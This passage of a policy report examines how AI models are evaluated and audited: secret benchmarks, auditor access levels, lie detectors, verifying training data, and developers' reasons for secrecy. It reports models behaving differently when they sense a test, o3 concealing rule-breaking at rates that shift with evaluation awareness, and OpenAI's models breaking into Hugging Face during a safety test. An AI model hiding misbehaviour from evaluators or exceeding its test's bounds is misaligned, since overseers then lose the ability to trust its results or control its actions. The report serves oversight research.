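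Cybersecurity questions can cost far more. In July 2026 Axios reported that EquiStamp, an evaluation company, had received a request for a harder version of a popular test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said the company would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. At that price, information about 100 flaws alone would cost $5 million to $10 million.

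The flaws would not stay secret for long either. If the evaluator tells the software's maker, the maker will fix the flaw and probably publish the details, which may end up in training data. If the evaluator keeps quiet to preserve the question, everyone who uses the software remains exposed. And when a model finds the flaw, the AI developer's logs will contain a working attack.

One frontier developer told Canal not to worry, because its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would be cheaper, but it could be risky. The week before the article appeared, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, during a safety test.

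### What only governments can supply

Some test questions cannot be bought because they depend on classified knowledge. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that CAISI and the US national laboratories continue to use classified datasets to test models for chemical and biological risks. This work builds on a 2024 agreement between the Departments of Commerce and Energy. Intelligence about hackers would likewise make cyber tests more realistic.

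Governments can't give all of this to developers because, as CSET points out, some intelligence would reveal the sources and methods behind it. A government can instead run the test itself, as with the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409, or turn the intelligence into something less sensitive.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department, took the second approach when it began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA experts used a top secret computing environment to see whether people could misuse Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for purposes such as developing nuclear weapons.

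After a year of this, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it, and they built a classifier from it that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as harmful or harmless.

The two sides then needed conversations to test the classifier on. The NNSA could not share classified examples, and Anthropic had to protect its users' chats. So Anthropic used sample prompts from the agency to generate artificial ones, more than 300 of them, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

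Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. With no false alarms, every error was a missed harmful prompt, and these misses made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts (0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73). If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.6% could still label all 80 correctly.

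In real use, harmful conversations are much rarer. If one in 1,000 conversations about nuclear subjects were harmful, and the classifier wrongly flagged 3% of the rest, it would raise about 30 false alarms for every real case. Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, for example in conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system, which summarised several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know about the classifier. Anthropic did not publish error rates for real traffic.

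The partnership shows that a government can pass on useful knowledge without giving away classified details. It is less convincing as an independent test, because Anthropic built the classifier and produced the prompts, with the NNSA checking the labels. The published results cover the classifier but not what the NNSA found in its year of testing, so the public doesn't know whether Claude could have helped someone work on a nuclear weapon if there had been no classifier.

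### Four possible holders

Developers, third-party evaluators and governments all hold test sets today. A neutral custodian would keep the questions, run the tests and report the scores, but would not build models or take money from anyone who does.

| Holder | Secrecy | Independence | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Good against rivals, but its own training staff may see the questions | None | Only what the developer chooses to allow |
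| Third-party evaluator | Good until it runs the test on the developer's computers | Weaker if the developer pays or controls access | Possible, unless a contract forbids it |
| Government | Best for classified material | Not paid by the developer, but may be its customer or promoter | Very limited when the test is secret by law |
| Neutral custodian | Depends on its security and on where the model runs | Best, if its funding is secure | Could let in reviewers from several sides |

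Developers should not be the only holders of a test that decides whether their model is safe enough to release. But they have the staff and computing power to find faults in tests, and OpenAI's audits discredited two on which frontier models, including its own, were scoring around 80%. An outside evaluator has less to gain from a good score, though Chan told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with a company because it gives them access voluntarily. Ownership matters too. Epoch ran FrontierMath but could not let another expert see the problems without OpenAI's consent.

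None of the tests described here has a neutral custodian. Epoch's blind test of the Google system came closest, but Epoch has taken money from OpenAI. A neutral custodian would need funding that developers and governments cannot easily withdraw, and security clearances if it wanted to hold classified questions. Like any evaluator, it would also have difficulty getting its questions to a model without the developer reading them.

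Another objection applies to all four holders, which is that outsiders can't judge the quality of a test they can't see. FrontierMath is a strong example. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together about 42% of the set, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). By then, developers had been announcing FrontierMath scores for well over a year.

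However, publishing a test does not guarantee that anyone will check it. The problems in SWE-bench Verified were public, yet OpenAI took a year and a half to report how many were faulty. Both tests needed somebody with the time and expertise to go through them. Outside experts can do this for a secret test if they agree to keep the questions confidential. The holder can also publish a few samples, a record of corrections and, once the test is no longer useful, the questions themselves (unless they concern nuclear weapons). A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the questions and published in advance, would let people confirm later that nobody had changed the questions, but not whether they were good.

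In some fields, tests don't have to be kept secret. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom published 68 mathematical conjectures that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The conjectures had no known answers that could leak, and anyone can check a published proof. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems on a budget of $300 per problem.

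A public test of this kind also becomes less useful as solutions appear, because developers may include them in the training data of later models. By late October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions. Epoch AI therefore compares the date of each solution with the date at which a model's training data ends. If the developers' published dates are right, the training data of every model it has tested so far ends before the first solution appeared. There is no comparable way to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because the grader needs the right answer and publishing it would be dangerous.

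## How much access does an audit need, and can secrets be protected?

An evaluator's findings depend on the quality of the test questions, how much access to the model the developer gives, what it explains and how much time it allows. Developers are reluctant to give more, partly because trade secrets could leak. Researchers have begun to measure how much extra access helps an auditor, and to look for ways to check a developer's data without taking a copy.

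### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues start from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which commits signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means. They divide access into access to the model, information about it, and time. The information covers training data, how the company deploys the model, the company's own test results and its safeguards. They then define three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3.

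| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Prompts and outputs, including the chain of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only versions and safety classifiers switched off | Output probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own examples | Activations, more flexible fine-tuning, the safety classifiers themselves |
| Training data | Topics and sources left out, dual-use topics kept, subjects of fine-tuning | Nothing | A detailed breakdown of the contents and how the developer selected them |
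| Internal tests | The company's statements about its results | A description of its methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | No more than AL1 | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Cases where the decision to release depends on the results |

Even AL1 allows more time than outside testers often get. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with one to three weeks can find obvious problems but usually can't design a new test or repeat one that failed.

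AL2 gives an evaluator no more information about training data than AL1, because no company appeared to have disclosed more. The paper includes a controlled search of the dataset in its longer list of possible disclosures, but not in any of the three levels.

Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today without much added risk. They doubt one kind of access can replace another, though some trade-offs are possible. For instance, an evaluator who can see output probabilities needs fewer samples, which partly makes up for a short deadline.

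People already use these labels differently. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use the same three names in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. But they put the raw chain of thought and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues put both at AL1. They also include the full training data in AL3, so a promise of "AL3 access" could mean a summary of the dataset or the dataset itself.

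### What an auditor gains from each resource

Goyal and colleagues tested how far data, compute and access to the model can make up for one another in an audit. "Data" here means the queries that the auditor can put to the model, not the model's training data. "Compute" means the size of the auditor's detector, a small neural network that takes in whatever the auditor can see and produces a finding. The researchers trained a detector 64 times for each combination of resources, on three tasks.

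| Task | Models audited | Queries | Detector size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Spot falsified answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, such as its loan approval rates for men and women. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller detectors. A larger detector reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

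The reason is that the gap depends only on the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. What the auditor lacks is enough of them. Suppose an auditor sends *n* queries, half for each group, and the model approves about half of each. If the auditor simply subtracts one approval rate from the other, the standard error is

√(0.25/(n/2) + 0.25/(n/2)) = 1/√n

or 0.5 with 4 queries and 0.1 with 100. A trained detector can do better than this, but it also needs a reasonable sample.

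Fairness is therefore a good subject for audits that keep the model secret. In *AudiFair*, Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) propose a cryptographic method for this. They warn that some earlier methods let a dishonest company pass unfairly, and that others require continuous checks involving real users.

In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. To make this hard to notice, the researchers chose a similar input for which the model was about as confident of the opposite answer. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen falsified answer than to a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

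Detectors that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50 however many queries they had. A "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it, so an auditor would have to know the model very well to see that it was wrong. Seeing the model's raw score as well, which shows how confident it was, raised the detectors' score by 0.08 on average. Hidden layers are the model's intermediate stages of calculation. Access to the one nearest the output added another 0.06, and access to the one nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably retains details of the input that later layers discard, so the auditor can see that they don't match the query. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more queries hardly helped.

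In this simulation, the developer passed on the internals for the substituted input without altering them. A developer willing to falsify answers might forge the internals too. Goyal and colleagues expect many layers to be harder to fake than one answer. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

For the third task, the researchers used existing transcripts in which a language model judged whether a statement was true. The model was instructed either to be truthful or to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The detector received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

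| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

(The 0.73 follows from the gain of about 0.17 that Goyal and colleagues report for the extra transcripts.) Adding a single hidden layer thus helped slightly more than using 30 times as many transcripts, and the best result needed both. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and making the detector 25 times as large added at most 0.035. If this held for frontier models, a developer could give an auditor most of the benefit by sharing the activations of one layer, without sharing the weights.

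However, the benefit varied between models. With the reply text alone, detectors scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. On Mistral, more transcripts could also make up for the lack of access to the model's internals. A regulator who set an access requirement after testing one model could easily get it wrong for another.

The detectors also did much worse on three kinds of lies they had not been trained on: claiming not to know the answer when a user said they wanted to do harm, giving such a user a different answer from the usual one, and contradicting the model's earlier description of itself. With full access and all the transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on these. On the changed answers, the detectors for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts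 usually made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, perhaps because the detectors learned to recognise when a model was following an instruction to lie. A detector could therefore look almost perfect in an auditor's tests but fail when a model lies without being told to.

All three audits were simulations. The first two used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, and the third used open-weight models that are probably much smaller than the frontier models an auditor would examine. A human auditor might find a better method with the same access, so the scores are not an upper limit. Nobody in the study had access to training data, so the study, like the 2025 auditing game, doesn't show how much training data alone would add to an audit.

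### When the model knows it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is one of the main arguments for letting evaluators see a model's internals. Evaluators can search the chain of thought for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without writing this down.

Anthropic found evidence that its Claude Mythos Preview model was sometimes aware it might be in a test without saying so. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, cites the figures. The model mentioned that it might be in a test 0.8% of the time, while Anthropic's analysis of its activations found unspoken signs of awareness 6.5% of the time. A later analysis used a different method, translating activations into words, and put the unspoken rate at 16%.

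Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this on OpenAI's o3 by editing its chain of thought. The rate of covert actions (rule-breaking that the model concealed) rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being evaluated, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness in two of its models, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

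Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access as a developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. For example, if the developer can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, outside evaluators should be able to as well. Apollo Research carries out this kind of evaluation, so it would benefit from the rule.

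The o3 experiment is the strongest evidence because it measured a change in behaviour. The figures for unspoken awareness depend on Anthropic's detectors, and the results on unfamiliar lies are a reason to be cautious about any detector used outside the conditions for which it was built. In *AuditBench*, tools that read a model's internals did little to help an AI agent find hidden behaviours.

There is still a fairly good case for giving evaluators more access, and much of that access does not require handing over the weights. The o3 experiment needed only the ability to edit the chain of thought. Developers could keep the weights on their own computers and give evaluators a controlled interface for editing the chain of thought, reading activations and suppressing particular signals.

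### What might leak

Hurel and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of access are most dangerous. They held three online workshops in late 2025 with evaluators, security specialists and people from frontier AI developers, and consulted 39 experts in all. Google supported the project. Their report rates each kind of access against risks such as theft of the model, tampering, accidental exposure and stolen passwords.

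The ability to change a model's weights or safeguards ranked as the most dangerous. Training data got a "high" rating for both accidental exposure and the risk that a rival could use it to reconstruct the developer's methods. Evaluation data got a "high" rating only for accidental exposure, although a list of a model's known weaknesses would help an attacker. A rival can also train its own model on the answers to ordinary queries, so refusing to share internals doesn't remove the danger of copying.

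Hurel and colleagues describe these ratings, which are expert judgements, as indicative. They found few public incidents to draw on, and most of their examples did not involve evaluators. In one that comes close, Meta released LLaMA to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the full weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In another case, Business Insider reported that a contractor for Anthropic had left open a folder of guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning the company's models. Developers already trust contractors with some of the information they withhold from evaluators, so an audit would not create an entirely new risk, though each extra person with access adds to it.

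Many of the safeguards that Hurel and colleagues recommend are standard practice in computer security. The developer gives evaluators only what each test requires, logs what they do and sets their accounts to expire automatically. Contracts can require evaluators to destroy data and report breaches. These measures make a leak less likely, but the evaluator still sees something secret. How much the evaluator has to see depends on the method, and at least four methods allow an evaluator to examine training data without receiving a copy.

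### A supervised data room

The simplest method is to have auditors inspect the data in a room on the developer's premises. The developer puts the dataset and its records on computers there that have no outside connection. It screens the auditors, gives them temporary accounts and has someone escort them. Software records every file they open. The auditors can read and search the data but can take away only notes that both sides have agreed on.

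Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use document rooms, escorts and similar controls. The main cost is staff time, which doesn't grow much with the size of the model unless the auditors need to search the whole dataset. But there is no known example involving a frontier model's training data, so the actual cost in that case is unknown.

An auditor who visits can check what is in the files but has to trust that these are the files the developer used. The developer has to trust the auditor, who will remember what they read and may visit a rival next. The developer could also use its control over the notes to remove an embarrassing finding.

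### Matching the data to the model

An auditor can check the first of these points by repeating parts of the training. The developer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. The auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints and trains the earlier one on the recorded data. If the result closely matches the later checkpoint, the record for that stretch is probably accurate. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains that training is nearly deterministic once the data, the settings and the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices) are known.

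The developer must not be able to rewrite the record after learning what the auditor will check. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes a solution in which the developer computes a cryptographic fingerprint of each piece of the record, then fingerprints of groups of fingerprints, until only one remains. The developer signs this last fingerprint. It can later reveal one batch of data, with the few fingerprints needed to show that the batch belongs to the signed record, and keep everything else secret.

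The cost depends on how much training the auditor repeats. Checking 1% of a run takes about 1% of the original computation, or about $1 million for a run that cost $100 million. If a tenth of the segments were falsified, 30 random checks would catch at least one about 96% of the time. If only one segment in 1,000 were false, the same number of checks would catch one about 3% of the time. The method is therefore likely to expose a large secret dataset but will probably miss a few planted documents.

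The developer might also have trained the model on other data before the record begins. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, raises this problem. Its solution is for the trust, or outside verifiers with a legal duty of secrecy, to check the sequence of checkpoints. Someone still has to see the data and the weights, but it doesn't have to be a government or a competitor.

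*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes checks that need less computation. In one, the developer commits to a random seed before training starts, so it can't later search for a seed that makes a false record look right. Another relies on the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. If a checkpoint does no better on the supposedly recent data than on other text, the record is suspect. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught every attack known from earlier research on proving how a model was trained. However, it is harder to show that the developer used no other data than to show that it used the data it listed.

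### Protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a secure enclave or trusted execution environment, whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. The auditor and the developer agree on a program, for example one that searches a dataset for hazardous biology. The developer encrypts the data, and the auditor encrypts any secret search terms. The chip then produces a signed statement identifying the program it has loaded, a step called remote attestation. Once both sides have checked this statement, they send their decryption keys to the enclave, and the program gives them only the kind of result they agreed to share.

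The same method works for tests of the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes earlier work in which auditors run safety benchmarks inside an enclave. Outsiders can then confirm which model the auditors tested and under what conditions, and that nobody changed the results. This could also solve the problem of private test sets, because the developer would never see the questions.

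Remote attestation shows that a particular program ran on particular files, but not that those files are the real training data. The developer could supply a cleaned-up copy unless an earlier fingerprint ties the audited files to the training run. Both sides also have to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has found a way around the chip's protections, for example by measuring its timing or power use.

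Charnock and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that secure enclaves and similar tools would probably have to become more efficient before anyone could use them reliably for large computations. They also mention that all parties have to be online at the same time. It is unclear how much it would cost to search a frontier developer's whole dataset this way.

### Sending questions to the data

An auditor may not need to read the data if the developer will run searches on request and return only the resulting numbers. The auditor could ask how many documents contain a canary token, what share of the text is synthetic, or how many benchmark questions appear word for word. These searches should take a manageable amount of time, judging by *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering the whole dataset took about a day and a half.

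On its own, the developer's answer proves very little, because the developer could search a different dataset or make the number up. An auditor can test for some false answers. For example, if the model recites a long passage from a book that the developer says is not in the data, the answer is suspect. For stronger evidence, the search has to run in protected hardware on data that the developer has already fingerprinted.

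Someone who can ask about one sentence after another could also gradually reconstruct a document, even if each question is harmless on its own. Among other controls, Hurel and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the answer barely depends on any single record. This protects the developer's data, but noise that hides the presence of one document also hides a canary token that occurs only once. An audit for rare documents would need exact answers and a strict limit on the number of questions.

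### Cryptographic proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies this idea to models built from decision trees. It requires that an honest developer can produce a valid proof of training, that no one can produce one without a dataset that yields the model under the stated training method, and that the proof reveals nothing else about the data or the model.

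*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called ZkAudit. The developer first publishes fingerprints of the dataset and the final weights, along with a proof that honest training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can then send a question in the form of a program, such as a search for copyrighted material. The developer runs the program privately and returns the answer with a second proof that it ran the program correctly on the same data and weights, so the auditor no longer has to trust the developer's report.

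But the auditor still has to trust the dataset. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* acknowledges that ZkAudit does not protect against poisoned data and that it reveals the model's architecture. A proof can't show whether the developer had a licence for a book or whether a record of origin is true, because those facts are not part of the computation. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) likewise excludes attacks in which the developer freely chooses or forges the dataset, as does other work on proofs of training. Confirming that customers are using the model in the proof requires a further check.

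The larger obstacle is the amount of computation required. ZkAudit worked on recommender systems and image classifiers, which are far smaller than frontier language models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a later system, Kaizen, that takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. On the same equipment, 10,000 steps would take over 100 days. The paper describes proving the full training process of a large language model as prohibitively compute-intensive. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, also describes proofs of training as at an early, prototype stage.

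Developers can reduce the work by proving only the last part of training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes such a proof for a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a model. The proof fails if the developer uses an example from outside the approved dataset, skips a step or exceeds a quota for some category of data. The examples stay hidden, and the developer can reveal rough counts if an overseer needs them. Somebody still has to decide which data to approve, and the proof doesn't cover what the model learned in pre-training.

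Liang and colleagues propose an audit that doesn't involve the training process. The auditor first decides what to measure, and the developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights. The auditor reveals the test texts only after that, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then runs the model on these texts and proves that the score is correct without showing the weights.

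For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, the proof took 131 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check. The researchers timed only the model's main operations, each separately, so a complete proof may take longer. If each of 1,000 test questions needed its own proof, the developer would need at least 36 hours. The proof also applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, which could behave slightly differently from the original.

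This is the largest model whose size is clear in any of these cryptographic studies, but the proof covers a test result, not training data. At best it gives a clue about the training data, since an unusually good score on a particular text can mean that the model memorised it. The developer also has to see the test questions to produce the proof, so they can't be kept secret for later tests.

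## Why do developers withhold data?

A supervised data room would let auditors inspect training data without taking a copy. Developers rarely offer this, so fear of leaks is probably not their only reason for withholding data. They also have to consider lawsuits, their users' privacy, release dates and investors. Some of these concerns justify keeping data from everyone, and others only from competitors.

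### What developers keep to themselves

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of public disclosure. The average score was about 41. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The companies disclosed least about training data, the computing power used for training, and how people use the finished models. They published more about tests, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, which outsiders would need to know to correct a score inflated by that overlap.

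The average had been 58 in 2024, but the drop probably overstates the change, because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped publishing how much computing power and energy its training used. Among the frontier developers, Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by 5.

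The scores in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggest that developers disclose what helps them sell their models. Developers got 93% of the available points for information about the user interface and 89% for capabilities, but only 7% for access to data. Customers need to know what a model can do before they buy it, but few ask what it was trained on.

Developers sometimes have no strong reason to withhold information. When the researchers asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators.

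### Trade secrets and theft

All the leading developers can copy the public web, so much of a company's advantage may come from how it selects and mixes its data, and from the tasks it writes for reinforcement learning. A competitor who learned these details could skip months of experiments, which matters because leads are short. According to Gertz and Kilcrease (2026), in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a leading model typically has only a few months before someone releases a better one and a comparable open-weight model becomes available for free.

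This also limits how long most secrets are worth keeping. If a model is no longer ahead after a year, its developer would lose much less by publishing the data mix then, although the developer may still use some of the same methods for newer models.

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba have all let anyone download the weights of their flagship models, yet they averaged only 30 on the 2025 index. If a company gives its rivals the model but not the data, the data is either more valuable to keep secret or riskier to admit to using, but the index can't show which. IBM and AI21 Labs, which also publish weights, averaged 81, but neither competes to build the most capable model.

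The case for secrecy also depends on the level of detail. A complete recipe would clearly help a competitor, while a list of broad categories would help much less. Not all developers accept this distinction. xAI, for example, has gone to court over a California law that requires only a summary of training data.

Theft by a foreign state is a more serious worry. Gertz and Kilcrease consider keeping America's lead over China a national security interest, and a published recipe would help Chinese developers as much as American ones. Records of which attacks get past a model's safeguards would also help criminals. But the experts RUSI consulted thought it more dangerous to let outsiders change a model's weights or safeguards than to let them read data. Developers have good reason to demand strong security from an overseer, but the risk of theft is a weak reason to tell it nothing.

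### Copyright

Copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to hide the records that show where their data came from. American courts can award between $200 and $150,000 for each work a company has infringed, depending partly on whether the company knew it was breaking the law.

The largest settlement so far is in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued over books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. As JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) explains, Judge William Alsup had ruled that AI companies could train on books they had legally bought but not on pirated copies. Anthropic's liability therefore depended on how it got the books.

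Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 works, at about $3,000 each. At $150,000 each, the total would have been

482,460 × $150,000 ≈ $72 billion

A court was unlikely to award that much, but a company's lawyers have to consider the possibility. The actual settlement was about 0.16% of Anthropic's reported valuation of $965 billion.

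Only books on an agreed list of Anthropic's pirated downloads qualified for payment. At the same rate of about $3,000 per book, a developer that published a list of another 100,000 pirated books could face claims of about $300 million.

The settlement did not make it safe for Anthropic to speak freely either. It ended claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, but not claims over what Claude writes or over anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that about 100 authors and publishers who had opted out were suing separately, and that three parties had appealed by early September, two of them over lawyers' fees.

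OpenAI's case shows how the same liability affects record-keeping. Judge Sidney Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2026) recounts that an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis in 2018. OpenAI made two datasets from the books, trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on them, and deleted the datasets in mid-2022. Its lawyers told the authors suing it that it had done so because it no longer used the datasets. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew that explanation and refused to discuss its reasons, citing the confidentiality of legal advice.

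Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over its lawyers' messages about the deletion. Stein overturned her order in February 2026 because OpenAI had not revealed any legal advice by mentioning non-use. Both judges rejected the authors' argument that the messages had furthered or concealed a crime. OpenAI later recovered versions of the datasets and gave them to the authors, who say these versions are incomplete.

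The messages matter because they might show what OpenAI knew. Stein notes that a finding of wilful infringement allows damages of up to $150,000 per work, while a successful good-faith defence can reduce them to $200. So a developer takes a risk whenever an employee writes down that a file came from a doubtful source. Overseers need complete and candid records, but a company that expects to be sued may prefer to have as few as possible.

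Nobody yet knows how much of this risk will remain. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, a kind of copying that needs no permission. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from the works and don't reproduce them, while the publishers say the companies copied without a licence to make competing products. If Stein agrees with OpenAI, a developer that got its books and articles legally will have less to fear from disclosing them, so every developer has a reason to wait for the ruling.

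Lawsuits can also expose far more than a list of files. Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* describes court filings unsealed in September 2026, in which OpenAI's head of ChatGPT called the company's products "largely substitutive" for publishers' work. Legal experts disagreed about whether this would destroy the fair-use defence or only damage it. A developer that shows internal documents to an overseer may worry that a court could later order the overseer to hand over its copies.

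### Personal data

Privacy was OpenAI's main argument for withholding ChatGPT conversations from The New York Times and other news organisations, which wanted to check how often the model reproduced their articles. The Times first asked for 120 million conversations and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample, arguing that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant ones.

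OpenAI had wanted to search the sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs itself and hand over only the results, but Wang ordered it to produce all of them with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that the company had failed to explain how its users' privacy was at risk, given the court's existing protective order. Stein upheld Wang's decision in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

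OpenAI later used the sample in its own defence, telling the court in October that its expert had found only 24 word-for-word copies of the publishers' text in the 20 million chats, or about one per 830,000 chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The figure comes from one side in a lawsuit, but it is more credible because the publishers' experts also have the chats and can check it. It may also be a poor guide to earlier versions of ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it installed a filter against such copying.

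The two sides still disagree about what OpenAI could have searched. In July the news organisations asked the court to penalise the company, alleging that it had spent two years misrepresenting its ability to search its training data and logs for copyrighted content. A spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026), and OpenAI denied them again in court in August (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). An overseer could easily face the same problem, because outsiders have no simple way to check a developer's claim that a search is impossible.

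Privacy is a good reason for developers to be careful about sharing users' chats. People who ask a chatbot about their health or marriage do not expect a newspaper's lawyers to read the conversation, and removing names doesn't always hide who wrote it. But privacy can't explain why a developer won't describe its filters or share its instructions to graders, since neither contains users' personal data.

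### Release dates and investors

An audit can delay a model's release, and a new model is worth most in its first months. Suppose a model can command a high price for six months before competitors catch up. A delay of 20 business days, the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose, would use up about 15% of that period. A developer can avoid most of the loss by giving evaluators a checkpoint while its own staff are still testing the model. Release dates are therefore a reason to limit an audit's length, but not its scope.

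The need to raise money may also lead developers to withhold data. Gertz and Kilcrease reported in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investor documents projected no profit before 2030 for OpenAI and 2028 for Anthropic. Until then, both companies need investors' money, and an alarming test result or a new legal claim could make it more expensive to raise. However, there is little direct evidence that investors have asked for secrecy. Listed companies must also tell shareholders about important risks, so going public may reveal information they would otherwise have kept private.

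### Secret from whom?

A motive can explain a company's silence without justifying it. The answer also depends on who is asking.

| Reason | Competitors and the public | An overseer with good security and a duty of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Justifies withholding detailed methods | Justifies rules against staff taking secrets to a rival |
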